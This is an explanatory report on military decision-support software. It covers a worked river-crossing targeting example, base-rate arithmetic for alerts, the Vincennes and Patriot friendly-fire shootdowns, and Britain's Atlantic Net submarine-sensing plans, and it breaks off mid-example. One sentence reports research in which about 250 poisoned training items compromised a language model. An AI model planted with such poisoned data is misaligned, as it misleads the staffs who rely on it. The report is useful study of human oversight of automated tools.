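# Algorithmic Decision Support for Military Commanders in Difficult Operational Domains

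## Decision-support tools and what makes a command decision hard

A military decision-support tool is software that gathers data and gives a commander or staff information, options or recommendations, which a person can accept or reject. Armed forces use these tools to identify aircraft, rank targets, schedule flights, plan ammunition deliveries and draft orders. The person formally makes the decision, but how much control they have in practice depends on what the software has done before they see its output and how long they have to review it.

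The literature has no agreed definition of decision-support tools. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, offers a workable one based on six functions: ingest, generate, enable, automate, share and interface. An invented request illustrates each function.

Suppose a corps headquarters, which directs several divisions, has troops due to cross a river after dark. In the morning the commander asks the staff which enemy rocket launchers could reach the crossing, and what the corps could hit them with before nightfall. The tool has already collected drone and satellite pictures, radar tracks of earlier rocket fire, intelligence reports and the positions of friendly guns, and linked them by place and time (ingest). It produces a list of fourteen probable launchers in order of danger, each with the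 friendly batteries in range (generate). The artillery officer maps only those fourteen, while the supply officer uses the same data to build a table of the shells each battery has left (enable). An allied brigade on the flank gets a version without the secret sources (share). Once the commander approves nine of the strikes, the tool writes the fire orders in the required format (automate). It then sends them directly to the computer system that controls the guns, so nobody has to retype them (interface).

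Only the generate function produces anything like advice. The other functions handle data, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco expect much of the gain to come from them. They also find the main obstacle there, because the data a tool needs often sits in slides and spreadsheets at individual units. Poor data handling can also get people killed, for example when planners move a building from the target list to the no-strike list but another headquarters keeps working from an old copy. A shared store of data makes that mistake much less likely.

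The automate function extends beyond making a decision to carrying it out. In the example, the software holds the fire orders until the commander decides. Software that sent them without waiting could use nearly the same code, but it would no longer be decision support.

### Kinds of software

The label "AI" covers programs that work in quite different ways. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue that the military debate should avoid the word as far as possible, because a criticism of one kind of system often doesn't apply to another. They are right that these systems fail in different ways, though getting people to drop the word may be too much to hope for.

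Rule-based software follows rules that engineers wrote in advance. For example, it marks a radar track as a threat if the track is fast and descending and gives no friendly identification signal. The Patriot and Aegis air-defence systems of the 1980s contained expert systems, which apply specialists' knowledge through such rules. Investigators can usually trace afterwards which rule the software applied. But if a case arises that the engineers never thought of, the software may treat it as an ordinary one.

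Optimisation software takes a stock of resources, a set of limits and a goal, and searches for the assignment that serves the goal best. Matching aircraft, weapons and refuelling tankers to targets is a problem of this type, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco compare it to the scheduling that parcel companies do every day. They estimate that software could cut the allocation step of air planning from 12–18 hours to perhaps a few hours, including human review, but they think choosing the right weapon for each target still needs experienced people. The parcel comparison somewhat understates the difficulty of military planning, because parcel companies don't have to plan for enemy attack. An optimiser can also produce a useless plan from correct calculations if its data are wrong, for example if the database lists a broken tanker as ready to fly.

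Image-recognition software learns from labelled pictures and attaches a label and a score to new ones. It tends to make mistakes when the new pictures differ from the old, and the score is a poor warning because a wrong label can still score highly. A classifier that learned to find tanks in European or winter scenes may miss them in a desert, and one that learned from sharp images may do badly when the only pictures available in combat are blurred. Wood and colleagues look at a South Korean anti-tank missile whose promoters advertise training on more than 800,000 frames, and calculate that this comes to less than ten hours of film. The comparison is a little unfair, since well-chosen stills vary far more than consecutive film frames, but a buyer can't tell from the count alone which conditions the pictures cover. Speech analysis can fail in a similar way, flagging a harmless local expression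 as suspicious if the training recordings lacked that dialect.

Language models generate text by predicting likely continuations, and staffs use them to summarise reports, answer questions and draft documents. Their typical error is a fluent statement that is false or nearly true. In a summary of the rules for using force, for example, a model may replace a legal term with an everyday synonym that has a different legal meaning. Attackers can also plant text in the training data, and Wood and colleagues cite research in which as few as 250 poisoned items were enough to compromise a model. These risks depend heavily on the task. The Pentagon's GAMECHANGER application uses a language model mainly to find policy documents and generates little new text, which Wood and colleagues judge avoids many of the difficulties.

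Real products combine these kinds of tool, so an error in one can pass to the next. Suppose an image model labels a timber lorry as a rocket launcher. The optimiser correctly works out which battery is best placed to hit it, and a language model writes a clear paragraph explaining the choice. The optimiser and the language model have both worked as designed, but the officer who reads the paragraph sees no sign of the labelling error.

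Most of these components are old. Decision-support systems date from the 1970s, when they relied on intricate decision trees. Specialists gradually built more of their knowledge into them. In the 1980s expert systems entered air defence, and early Tomahawk cruise missiles navigated by matching the ground below to a stored terrain map. Developers later shifted from writing rules to training models on data, which made it possible to search drone video, intercepted calls and social-media posts automatically. Language models then let users draft text and ask questions in plain English. By March 2026 the US military was using one such platform, the Maven Smart System, in every regional command, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). In May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their systems on its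 classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). By then the United States had struck more than 13,000 targets in its war on Iran. AI tools helped to digest intelligence, rank targets and assemble strike packages, according to Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026).

### The targeting cycle and where a person can step in

Much of the controversy concerns tools used in the targeting cycle, the repeated steps of finding, checking, approving, striking and assessing a target. A student guide from the US Joint Chiefs of Staff divides the cycle into six phases. The commander's objectives come first. Staff then develop and prioritise targets, and analyse which capabilities could affect them. The commander decides and assigns forces, the forces plan and carry out their missions, and an assessment of the results informs the next round.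 For unexpected targets, the Department of Defense's (2018) joint targeting manual sets out a quicker sequence: find, fix (establish the location), track, target and engage.

Some strike requests fit neither the planned procedure nor the quick one. Planned air strikes run on a 72-hour cycle, and the target list closes 36 hours before the flying day starts. A few aircraft stand by for unexpected targets. If a commander suddenly wants two dozen already-planned targets hit tomorrow, the request is too late for the plan and too large for the standby aircraft. Much of the case for faster planning software rests on the need to handle such requests. *Beyond Targeting* describes how this problem repeatedly frustrated General Tommy Franks during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, as one of its two authors witnessed.

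A course of action is a plan for which forces do what, when and where to achieve a stated aim, so it is broader than a list of targets. For the river crossing, one course of action might be to destroy the launchers first and cross at midnight, while another might be to leave them alone and cross upstream, out of their range. Software can generate such plans and rank them, but ranking requires a score, and someone has to decide how many hours of delay are worth one bridge. Presentation also matters, because a staff shown three neatly ranked plans may not look for a fourth.

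In the river example a person can intervene at five points:

- **Setting the task.** The commander asks about launchers near the crossing, and someone decides which vehicles count as launchers.
- **Setting thresholds.** Someone chooses the score above which the tool shows a vehicle as a probable launcher.
- **Checking an output.** An analyst opens the picture behind an alert, or asks for another drone pass.
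- **Approving.** The commander orders or refuses the strike.
- **Stopping.** Someone cancels the mission before the guns fire or, with some weapons, after launch.

Public reassurances about military AI focus on human approval, but the approving officer sees only what the software's task and threshold have let through. In Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*, commanders distinguish AI that supports the kill chain, a common name for the steps from finding a target to striking it, from AI that controls it. INSS's *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, an essay from the US National Defense University, proposes giving software more latitude in collecting and classifying data while requiring immediate human approval for designating and engaging targets. This is a sensible way to ration human attention, but a classification error from the less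 supervised stage can reach the approver presented as fact.

Militaries may be moving away from having a person approve each action. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new targeting doctrine, which it has not published. *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the doctrine opens the way to more use of AI in designating targets. *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?* (Wondrasek, 2026) draws on the same report and quotes the phrase "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The phrase appears to mean that the person in such a system no longer approves each action and can only stop it.

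US policy classifies weapons by who selects the target. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) counts a weapon system as autonomous if, after activation, it can select targets and attack them with no further input from an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon system is intended to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. A tool that only recommends targets fits neither definition, and Rosen and Anderson-Samways object in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the directive therefore leaves it out.

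### What makes a domain hard

Scheduling ammunition trucks behind a quiet front is laborious, but planners can mostly count what they have and correct a mistake the next day. In a hard domain, they lack some of these advantages. The data may be sparse or ambiguous, as when a sonar operator hears only a faint noise that could be a submarine, a trawler or a whale. Time may also be short. An air-defence crew can have minutes to identify an approaching aircraft. Software that speeds up everything except the checking makes this worse. Critics warned of this at a Washington hearing in September 2026, as Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

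The enemy also uses deception. The Department of Defense lists jamming, spoofing and decoys among the causes of failure in weapon systems, and the same methods work on software that only gives advice. For example, an enemy can place a plywood launcher under a camouflage net to cause a false alarm, which is an alert for an object that is not of the type being sought. Few civilian uses of image recognition face an opponent who builds objects for that purpose.

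Past examples may be few, and the missing ones may be those that matter most. In aircraft maintenance, Wood and colleagues note, a catastrophic failure often destroys the aircraft's data along with the aircraft, so a model built from the records is trained mostly on aircraft that survived. Finally, some errors cannot be undone. NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake in 1999, and a US aircraft struck a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco cite both as errors that happened despite large staffs and rigorous procedures, which is a reason to compare any tool with the human record rather than perfection.

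These features make one another worse. Commanders usually resolve an ambiguous picture by taking a second look, but there may not be time for one, and an enemy who knows how the second look works can prepare for that too.

Under such pressure, people can trust a tool too much or too little. They show automation bias when they rely on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants, and algorithm aversion when they reject its output even though it is more reliable than the alternative. Determining which problem a staff has requires knowing how often the tool's alerts are right, which can be very different from its advertised accuracy.

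### Why most alerts can be wrong

A tool might examine 10,000 objects, of which 100 are real targets. If it finds 90% of the targets and wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,900 objects, it produces 90 correct alerts and 495 false alarms. About 15% of the 585 alerts the staff receives are therefore correct.

Nothing has malfunctioned. The tool classified 9,495 of the 10,000 objects correctly, so its maker could truthfully call it 95% accurate. (A program that never flagged anything would score 99%.) The low figure comes from the base rate, the share of all the objects examined that really belong to the class sought. Here it is 1%, and a small error rate on a huge number of harmless objects swamps a high success rate on a few targets. With the same tool and a different base rate, the result changes completely:

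| Real targets among 10,000 objects | Correct alerts | False alarms | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | about 500 | 2% |
| 100 | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 450 | 67% |
| 5,000 | 4,500 | 250 | 95% |

In general, if *p* is the base rate, *s* the share of real targets the tool finds and *f* the share of other objects it wrongly flags, the share of alerts that are correct is *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). The calculation is easier to do mentally with odds. An alert from this tool multiplies the odds that an object is a target by 0.90/0.05, or 18. Odds of 1 to 99 become 18 to 99, which is the 15% probability given above, and even odds become 18 to 1. Half the alerts are correct when one object in 19 is a target.

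In the first case, an officer who approves all 585 alerts orders 495 wrong strikes, and one who dismisses them all lets 90 real targets go. Suppose a stricter threshold lowers the false-alarm rate to 1% but the tool then finds only 70% of the targets. The staff gets 70 correct alerts and 99 false ones, so about 41% are right, but the tool misses 30 targets instead of 10. The software cannot settle whether that is a good trade, because the answer depends on what a missed launcher would do to the crossing and on who is standing near the wrongly flagged vehicles.

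Checking the alerts helps more, provided the check is independent. If the 585 alerts are checked with a second sensor that has the same error rates, about 81 real targets and 25 false alarms remain, so roughly 77% of the remaining alerts are right. This figure holds only if the two sensors make unrelated mistakes. A plywood launcher that fools one camera will probably fool another, but a heat sensor might show that it never gives off engine heat.

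The commander also has some control over the base rate by choosing where to search. In a wood from which the enemy fired rockets last night, perhaps one vehicle in five is a launcher, and about 82% of the tool's alerts would be right. Across a whole province, the figure might fall to 15% or lower. These calculations assume that the 90% detection rate and 5% false-alarm rate are fixed, but both are only test results, and an enemy can raise the false-alarm rate overnight by building enough plywood decoys.

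## Air defence crews and the Aegis and Patriot shootdowns

Air-defence crews look for very few real targets among many harmless aircraft, and may have a minute or less to check an alert. In 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner although the ship's equipment had tracked it correctly. In 2003 US Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 after the software classified both aircraft as missiles.

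### From radar echo to missile launch

Air-defence software combines successive radar echoes from the same object into a track, a numbered record of its position, course, speed and altitude. The system also sends the object a radio query, known as identification friend or foe (IFF), and a working transponder on the aircraft replies with a code in one of several modes. Modes 1, 2 and 4 are military, and Mode 4 is encrypted. Airliners use Mode 3, but any aircraft can answer in it. A valid encrypted reply is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but silence is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because friendly transponders can fail.

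The next step is to classify the track. On the Vincennes, operators did this by weighing the radar data and IFF replies against airline schedules and intelligence. Patriot's software does more of the classification itself. It compares the track's flight profile with stored criteria and shows the crew a symbol for the result, such as an incoming missile.

What remains for the crew depends on the operating mode. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, draws on more than 35 years' experience with the system, much of it as an Army psychologist. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, so it has gone beyond decision support. (US policy on autonomous weapons makes special provision for defensive systems that a crew supervises.)

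Engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system designed to intercept the first missiles of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Patriot operates much lower, among friendly aircraft and radar tracks that are hard to identify. Hawley calls its automatic logic "brittle", meaning unreliable in unusual situations, and objects that the mode is nearly all-or-nothing, with few points at which operators can influence an engagement. When Patriot entered service in 1984, the Army's guidance to crews was not to use automatic mode. But ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to manage each step of an engagement, and the Army came to rely on the mode after crews used it against Iraqi Scuds in 1991.

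### Seven minutes over the Strait of Hormuz

In July 1988 Iran and Iraq were at war, and US warships were escorting tankers through the Persian Gulf. The Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that links a long-range radar to computers, displays and missiles. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). His team could compare the ship's data tapes with the crew's testimony.

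On the morning of 3 July the Vincennes was in a gun battle with Iranian small boats. Four minutes after the ship opened fire, an Iran Air Airbus took off for Dubai, 27 minutes late, from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airliners shared with fighters. The Vincennes crew had reason to expect an attack, because Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to the airfield and intelligence had warned of trouble over the American holiday weekend. In the table, times are local and distances are in nautical miles.

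| Time | What the system recorded | What the crew reported or did | What Captain Rogers did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | Aircraft 47 miles away, answering in Mode 3 with code 6760 | An operator labels it "unknown-assumed enemy" | Fights the gunboats |
| 10:18 | 44 miles, 2,500 feet, climbing | The identification supervisor checks the airline schedule | Fights the gunboats |
| 10:19 | 40 miles, about 4,000 feet | The ship sends its first radio warning | Fights the gunboats |
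| 10:20 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet, still only code 6760 | The supervisor reports a military code and a possible F-14; another operator tags the track "F-14" on the large display | Contends with a jammed gun |
| 10:21 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | An officer jumps up and says "possible COMAIR" (commercial aircraft) | Raises a hand to acknowledge; the ship gets approval to fire at 20 miles, after a warning |
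| 10:22 | 20 miles, about 10,000 feet | Warnings continue without reply | Holds fire |
| 10:23 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet, 371 knots | Reports say the aircraft is descending and speeding up | Decides to fire at about the end of this minute |
| 10:24 | 10 miles, 12,950 feet at launch | The crew launches two missiles | Turns the firing key |

The missiles hit the Airbus at 13,500 feet, killing all 290 people aboard. It had climbed steadily since take-off and never left its airway.

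The F-14 report probably began with an IFF interrogation aimed at the wrong place. The identification supervisor had a separate indicator that showed IFF replies only from a set distance from the ship. The operator had to adjust that distance by hand as an aircraft moved. For almost 90 seconds the indicator stayed pointed at Bandar Abbas while the Airbus flew away. Investigators think a military aircraft on the ground there replied, and that unusual atmospheric conditions carried its signal to the ship. The supervisor saw Mode 2 code 1100, which US intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s. The ship's main system, which ties every reply to a particular track, never recorded that code for the airliner.

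The altitude error is harder to explain. The petty officer who coordinated track information called out that the aircraft was descending, although the readout at that console would have shown it climbing. A Navy medical team suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person under stress unconsciously distorts new information to fit an expected attack. Fogarty also allowed that the petty officer may have called out only the shrinking range and that listeners may have mistaken the numbers for altitude. Errors of memory added to the confusion. Several of the crew recalled 7,800 feet, an altitude the tapes show the airliner passing 33 seconds after the missile hit it.

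Nobody in the chain of command caught the mistake. The captain's air-warfare adviser passed on the report that the aircraft was descending without looking at the readout on his own console. Rogers was watching the gunboats and relied on spoken reports because he believed the operators were better trained to read the consoles. The senior officers' large shared display could not show altitude in real time.

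The senior officers who reviewed the case disagreed about how much this mattered. General George Crist, head of Central Command, thought the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, doubted that it was decisive, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked. Crist's argument is stronger, because Rogers had already held fire at 20 miles when the ship had detected no radar emissions from the aircraft, so contrary evidence could still affect the decision.

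A second ship, USS Sides, was about 18 miles away and had the same aircraft on radar. Its captain judged the aircraft no threat, and some of the crew thought it was a passenger flight. Their task was easier because Sides was not in the gun battle and the airliner was not heading towards it. The base rate also favoured an airliner. The investigators listed eight F-14 patrols from Bandar Abbas in the previous eight days, while the airfield had ten civilian flights scheduled for 3 July alone. But the gun battle made a fighter more likely, because Iranian jets had flown during a similar clash in April.

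### Whether Aegis identified the airliner

*What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026), a paper about an experiment on trust in machine advice, uses the Vincennes shootdown as an example of algorithm aversion. It says that Aegis "correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner" and that the crew rejected this output. The official record does not support this account.

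Aegis reported the correct altitude, speed, course and transponder code, but it did not identify the aircraft as civilian. Its radar operators could not tell a large aircraft from a small one, and Crowe wrote that Aegis was "never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft". People assigned the identities in the record, first "unknown-assumed enemy" and then "F-14". The Mode 3 code did not prove that the aircraft was civilian, because US forces had seen Iranian military aircraft use that mode and follow civilian air routes.

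A careful reader of the data would still have leaned towards identifying the aircraft as an airliner. Fogarty concluded that if Rogers had relied only on the system's information, he "might not have engaged". Kahn and colleagues make a stronger claim than this, and the word "rejected" is also doubtful because, by Crist's account, the adviser never looked at the altitude readout. That account rests on testimony, since investigators could not recover data from the senior officers' own displays. The identification supervisor, by contrast, believed a misleading machine output. The crew neglected one display and trusted another, which makes this a poor example of algorithm aversion.

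The spoken account of events persisted after the engagement. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* recounts that Crowe first told the public the aircraft was diving at more than 500 miles per hour, outside its normal corridor. The ship had reported the aircraft descending at 445 knots, or about 510 miles per hour, but the tapes showed it climbing at roughly 380 knots.

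### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews had the job of stopping ballistic missiles. They could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's transmissions.

On the night of 22 March, an RAF Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. As it began its descent, a Patriot battery's display wrongly showed it as an anti-radiation missile heading straight for the battery. The Patriot crew interrogated the track and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

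The British inquiry, which the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises, found several causes. The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, so they were broad enough to fit a descending Tornado. The inquiry thought they should have covered only the weapons that Iraq was known to have. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning. The battery could interrogate in encrypted Mode 4 but had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, the unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. (Loading them would have helped only if the Tornado's transponder could still answer, which a complete power failure would have ruled out.)

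The battery was also isolated because its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew contacted headquarters through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery and had little view of the wider air traffic. They had trained on generic threats, had little practice in spotting false alarms, and had learned to engage early and trust the system. The inquiry judged that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

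US Central Command, by contrast, attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder and found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" within the rules, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). An encrypted reply from the transponder would have prevented the engagement. But the British list of causes is more useful, because an air-defence system that fires on a friendly aircraft because one component has lost power has too few safeguards.

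After the Tornado shootdown, commanders told batteries to keep their launchers on standby. The software could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready, which was meant to give crews a chance to recheck the target. This safeguard failed on 2 April, when Patriot operators mistook an F/A-18 near Karbala for a ballistic missile and fired two interceptors, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

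Accounts of the last step differ. According to a Central Command summary described in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. According to Hawley, who led the Army's later review of Patriot crews, the officer in charge said "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. The batteries were in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired by itself. Hawley's version explains more, but the two may be compatible, since he calls the order "tantamount to an order to engage" and investigators may have recorded it as one.

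Before that order, two batteries and the command centre had all reported a missile, and each report made the other crews more confident. But the reports were not independent. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference, which could have affected both batteries' radars.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed Patriot's performance throughout the campaign. The system engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened its assigned areas. Eight engagements succeeded and the ninth probably did, and none of the missiles caused casualties or damage. This record is an argument for automation. However, the same batteries operated among some 41,000 coalition sorties, about 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. The two mistaken shootdowns were a small fraction of those flights, roughly one in 20,000, but they made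 up 18% of the 11 engagements by US units.

The board was puzzled that nobody had fixed Mode 4, which had already performed badly in many exercises. Hawley (2007) reports in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* that operational tests had also repeatedly shown the software misclassifying tracks. Developers did not fully address the problem, and warnings about it did not reach crew training. Operators went on believing that Patriot would not confuse an aircraft with a missile, which was an automation bias the Army had taught them.

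### Why a general rule about trust fails

An order to trust the machine more might have led the Vincennes air-warfare adviser to believe the altitude readout, but it would also have encouraged the identification supervisor to believe the stray F-14 code. Patriot crews were, in effect, already under such an order.

An order to trust the machine less might have saved the Tornado, but a crew that hesitates over every alert will also hesitate over real missiles, of which there were nine. Crews would also find it hard to act on general doubt in a minute, because they wouldn't know what to check.

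Crews need to know which outputs are measurements, which are inferences, and how often each is wrong in current conditions. The airliner's altitude was a measurement, and the ship's radar and the aircraft's transponder both showed it climbing. Patriot's "anti-radiation missile" label was an inference from a loosely defined flight profile and the lack of a reply.

A rough calculation shows how weak that inference could be. Suppose an enemy missile never answers an interrogation and a friendly aircraft fails to answer one time in a hundred. Silence then multiplies the odds that a track is hostile by 100, so odds of 1 to 4,000 rise only to 1 to 40. The flight profile would have to multiply them by another 40 to make them even, and criteria that also fit a Tornado descending to land are unlikely to do that. For anti-radiation missiles, the starting odds were probably even lower, because all nine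 of the real targets were ballistic missiles. During a missile barrage, the starting odds are much higher, and the same symbol may justify firing immediately.

Acting on such a calculation takes time, and how much depends partly on design and deployment. Rogers learned of the aircraft less than four minutes before deciding to fire. Showing altitude on the display would not have given him more time, but it would have made it possible to check the altitude at a glance.

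### Remedies, and a shootdown in 2024

Fogarty recommended that the Navy consider adding altitude to the large Aegis displays and making the IFF indicator follow the selected track. He also wanted exercises in which some target drones would fly like airliners. The Secretary of Defense approved the report's recommendations in August 1988 with some changes, though that doesn't show what the Navy later installed. The Secretary also withdrew a letter of censure that Crist had issued to the air-warfare adviser, and nobody was punished.

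Britain acted more visibly on the Tornado inquiry. By May 2004 the Ministry of Defence was implementing the inquiry's recommendations, including an IFF check with a control authority after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure.

The Defense Science Board wanted Patriot operators to have more control, supported by new software, displays and training. The Army developed a software release to address many of the problems from Iraq, and Hawley's team took part in its operational test. Improving the training was probably harder. An Army board had criticised Patriot training as "rote drills", and the general who commissioned Hawley's review asked how to keep a crew alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The Army later began to back away from fully automatic operation, "albeit slowly", according to Hawley in *Controlling armed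 robots*. In 2017 he still thought the Army had not fully grasped how poorly Safeguard's automation suited Patriot's crowded airspace.

Crews still misidentify aircraft. On 22 December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg, another Aegis ship, fired on two US Navy Super Hornets in the Red Sea, destroying one and narrowly missing the other. Nobody was killed or seriously hurt. The Navy released its investigation a year later, and Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025) describes how one pilot, descending towards the carrier, watched the missile rise and then turn towards the jet. Like the Tornado, the jet was a friendly aircraft returning home. This similarity doesn't mean automation was the cause, since an Aegis crew can also misidentify an aircraft by hand, as the Vincennes crew did.

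## Hunting submarines with uncrewed sensors in the North Atlantic

Submarine hunters usually have more time than an air-defence crew, but much less information. The Vincennes had a steady radar track of the airliner it shot down, whereas radar cannot detect a submerged submarine because seawater absorbs radio waves. Navies therefore search mainly by sound, but modern submarines are very quiet. Britain wants uncrewed vessels and software to do much of the listening in the North Atlantic, under a programme called Atlantic Bastion. In November 2026 the government announced which company would run the first phase, Atlantic Net, but the service has not started.

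### Why submarines are hard to hear

Passive sonar listens through hydrophones, or underwater microphones, which pick up a submarine's machinery along with fishing boats, whales and waves. During the Cold War the United States laid hydrophones on the seabed in a secret network, SOSUS, and operators located submarines by comparing the signals from several of them. At its height SOSUS employed about 4,000 people at 20 sites, as Salisbury (2025) recounts in *Atlantic Bastion*. Active sonar sends out a pulse and listens for the echo. It can find a submarine that makes no noise, but the pulse reveals the sender's position.

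Sound bends as it travels in the sea because temperature, salinity and pressure change its speed. A submarine below one layer of water can be almost inaudible to a hydrophone above that layer. According to Forces News, John Aitken, a former deputy director of submarines in the Royal Navy, told MPs that people wrongly think of the sea as uniform.

These conditions can hide even a noisy submarine such as Russia's Oscar class, which should be fairly easy to track because it has two reactors and two propeller shafts. *The Atlantic Bastion* (Kaushal and Black, 2025), a study for the Royal United Services Institute in London, explains that sound carries poorly through the polar front, where warm Atlantic water meets Arctic water in the Barents Sea. In the early 1990s, a Russian and an American submarine collided there after failing to detect each other.

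Software that classifies sounds needs training recordings, and recordings of the most important targets are scarce. Kaushal and Black count only six submarines in Russia's quietest attack class, the Yasen. The sound of each one varies with its speed and the water around it, and navies keep their recordings secret. Trials can use a friendly submarine instead. An Italian submarine took part in 2025 tests of new submarine-hunting technology with NATO's maritime research centre, CMRE, according to the centre's *Emerging and Disruptive Technologies for Autonomous Anti-Submarine Warfare*. Researchers can check detections against a friendly submarine's known position, but its machinery doesn't sound like a Yasen's.

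Communication is difficult too. Acoustic messages travel slowly through water, and an enemy can hear them. Radio is faster, but a small underwater vehicle has to surface to use it. Kaushal and Black note that much of the data from such vehicles therefore doesn't arrive in real time. Communication is also slow for Russian submarines. Russian authors estimate that high-frequency radio can send them about 1.2 kilobits per second, so a 10-megabyte cruise missile mission file would take more than 18 hours.

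### What Britain has tested and what it plans

In Atlantic Net, a contractor will own and operate the equipment under naval oversight. According to the Ministry of Defence's tender notice, *Atlantic Net* (2025), the service will provide information directly to the "Maritime Operational Commander ashore". The sensors will form a tripwire, mainly in the gap between Greenland, Iceland and the UK that Russian submarines use to reach the Atlantic.

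The second phase is meant to link Navy-owned uncrewed vessels with Type 26 frigates, Astute-class submarines and P-8A Poseidon patrol aircraft, according to Naval News' *UK Takes First Acquisition Steps for Atlantic Net ASW ISR Capability* (2025). The uncrewed vessels include the Type 92, a surface vessel that would hunt alongside the frigates, and the Type 93, a very large underwater vehicle.

Some of the simpler equipment is already in use. The Royal Navy appears to have operated underwater gliders since 2021, and it ordered more in 2026. A glider sinks and rises by changing its buoyancy, and its wings turn that movement into slow forward travel. Molinelli (2026) writes in *More underwater gliders and profiling floats for the Royal Navy from Teledyne* that the Navy's model weighs about 70 kg and can stay at sea for months. A glider from the same family took 221 days to cross the Atlantic.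 Gliders measure temperature and salinity, which helps sonar crews predict how far away they can detect a submarine.

In the four months to April 2026, companies showed the Royal Navy seabed listening systems, uncrewed boats towing hydrophones, and aerial drones carrying sonobuoys, which are small floating hydrophones that radio what they pick up. The Royal Navy (2026) called the demonstrations successful but gave no detection or false-alarm rates.

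BAE Systems' *Full steam ahead* (2026) gives more detail about one set of tests. A drone dropped two sonobuoys and returned to its ship for reloading in under 41 minutes, although the ship stayed in harbour. An uncrewed boat off Norway streamed live acoustic data to Aberdeen, while a site in Connecticut sent recordings from past missions. BAE says every demonstration met the Navy's target of turning captured data into something usable in less than an hour. The tests are good evidence that the data can move fast enough, but they don't show that the system can find a submarine, because BAE reports no detections. The Navy gave the Atlantic Net contract to another company.

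Under AUKUS, a security partnership between Australia, the UK and the United States, the three countries are developing an algorithm to help patrol aircraft process acoustic data. The UK defence minister Al Carns confirmed the work, as UK Defence Journal reported, but gave no performance figures. Cooperation makes sense if each country has too few recordings of its own.

The timetable has slipped. In December 2025 General Sir Gwyn Jenkins, the head of the Navy, promised that the first sensors would be in the water in 2026 (Willett 2025, *UK takes further programme steps on 'Atlantic Bastion' ASW concept*). In spring 2026 the Navy still hoped to start the service by the end of the year (Scott 2026, *UK set to decide Atlantic Net mission partner*). In November the ministry announced an agreement with Ocean Infinity Solutions, opening the way to £90 million of investment. Jenkins then said the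 network would be operational "within months" (Allison 2026, *UK Atlantic Net sub-hunting network to go live within months*). Forces News' *Atlantic Net* gives a date of September 2027 for a minimum capability and February 2028 for covering an area three times as large.

The Navy-owned vessels are further off. *Britain calls in industry for fleet of drone submarines* (Allison, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the Navy was still inviting companies to register interest in the Type 93 and had not set a requirement. The budget is also unclear. Naval News' *UK DIP Details Platform Types to Underpin Royal Navy Hybrid Force Structure* reports an extra £1.5 billion over four years for Atlantic Bastion, while Dods Political Intelligence's *The Defence Investment Plan* gives the same sum for the whole "Hybrid Navy", which also includes uncrewed missile vessels.

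### From a faint hum to a command decision

Suppose a sensor south of Iceland picks up a faint, steady hum. Under the arrangement Salisbury describes, algorithms first sort the contractor's data and pass on what looks important. Nobody listens to the hum at this stage, so whoever set the software's threshold determines whether it is passed on.

Suppose that 1% of such hums come from submarines. The classifier then finds a pattern that is 20 times likelier from a submarine than from anything else. The odds rise from 1 to 99 to 20 to 99, which is a probability of about 17%. (This is the same odds calculation as for the rocket launchers, applied to a single contact.)

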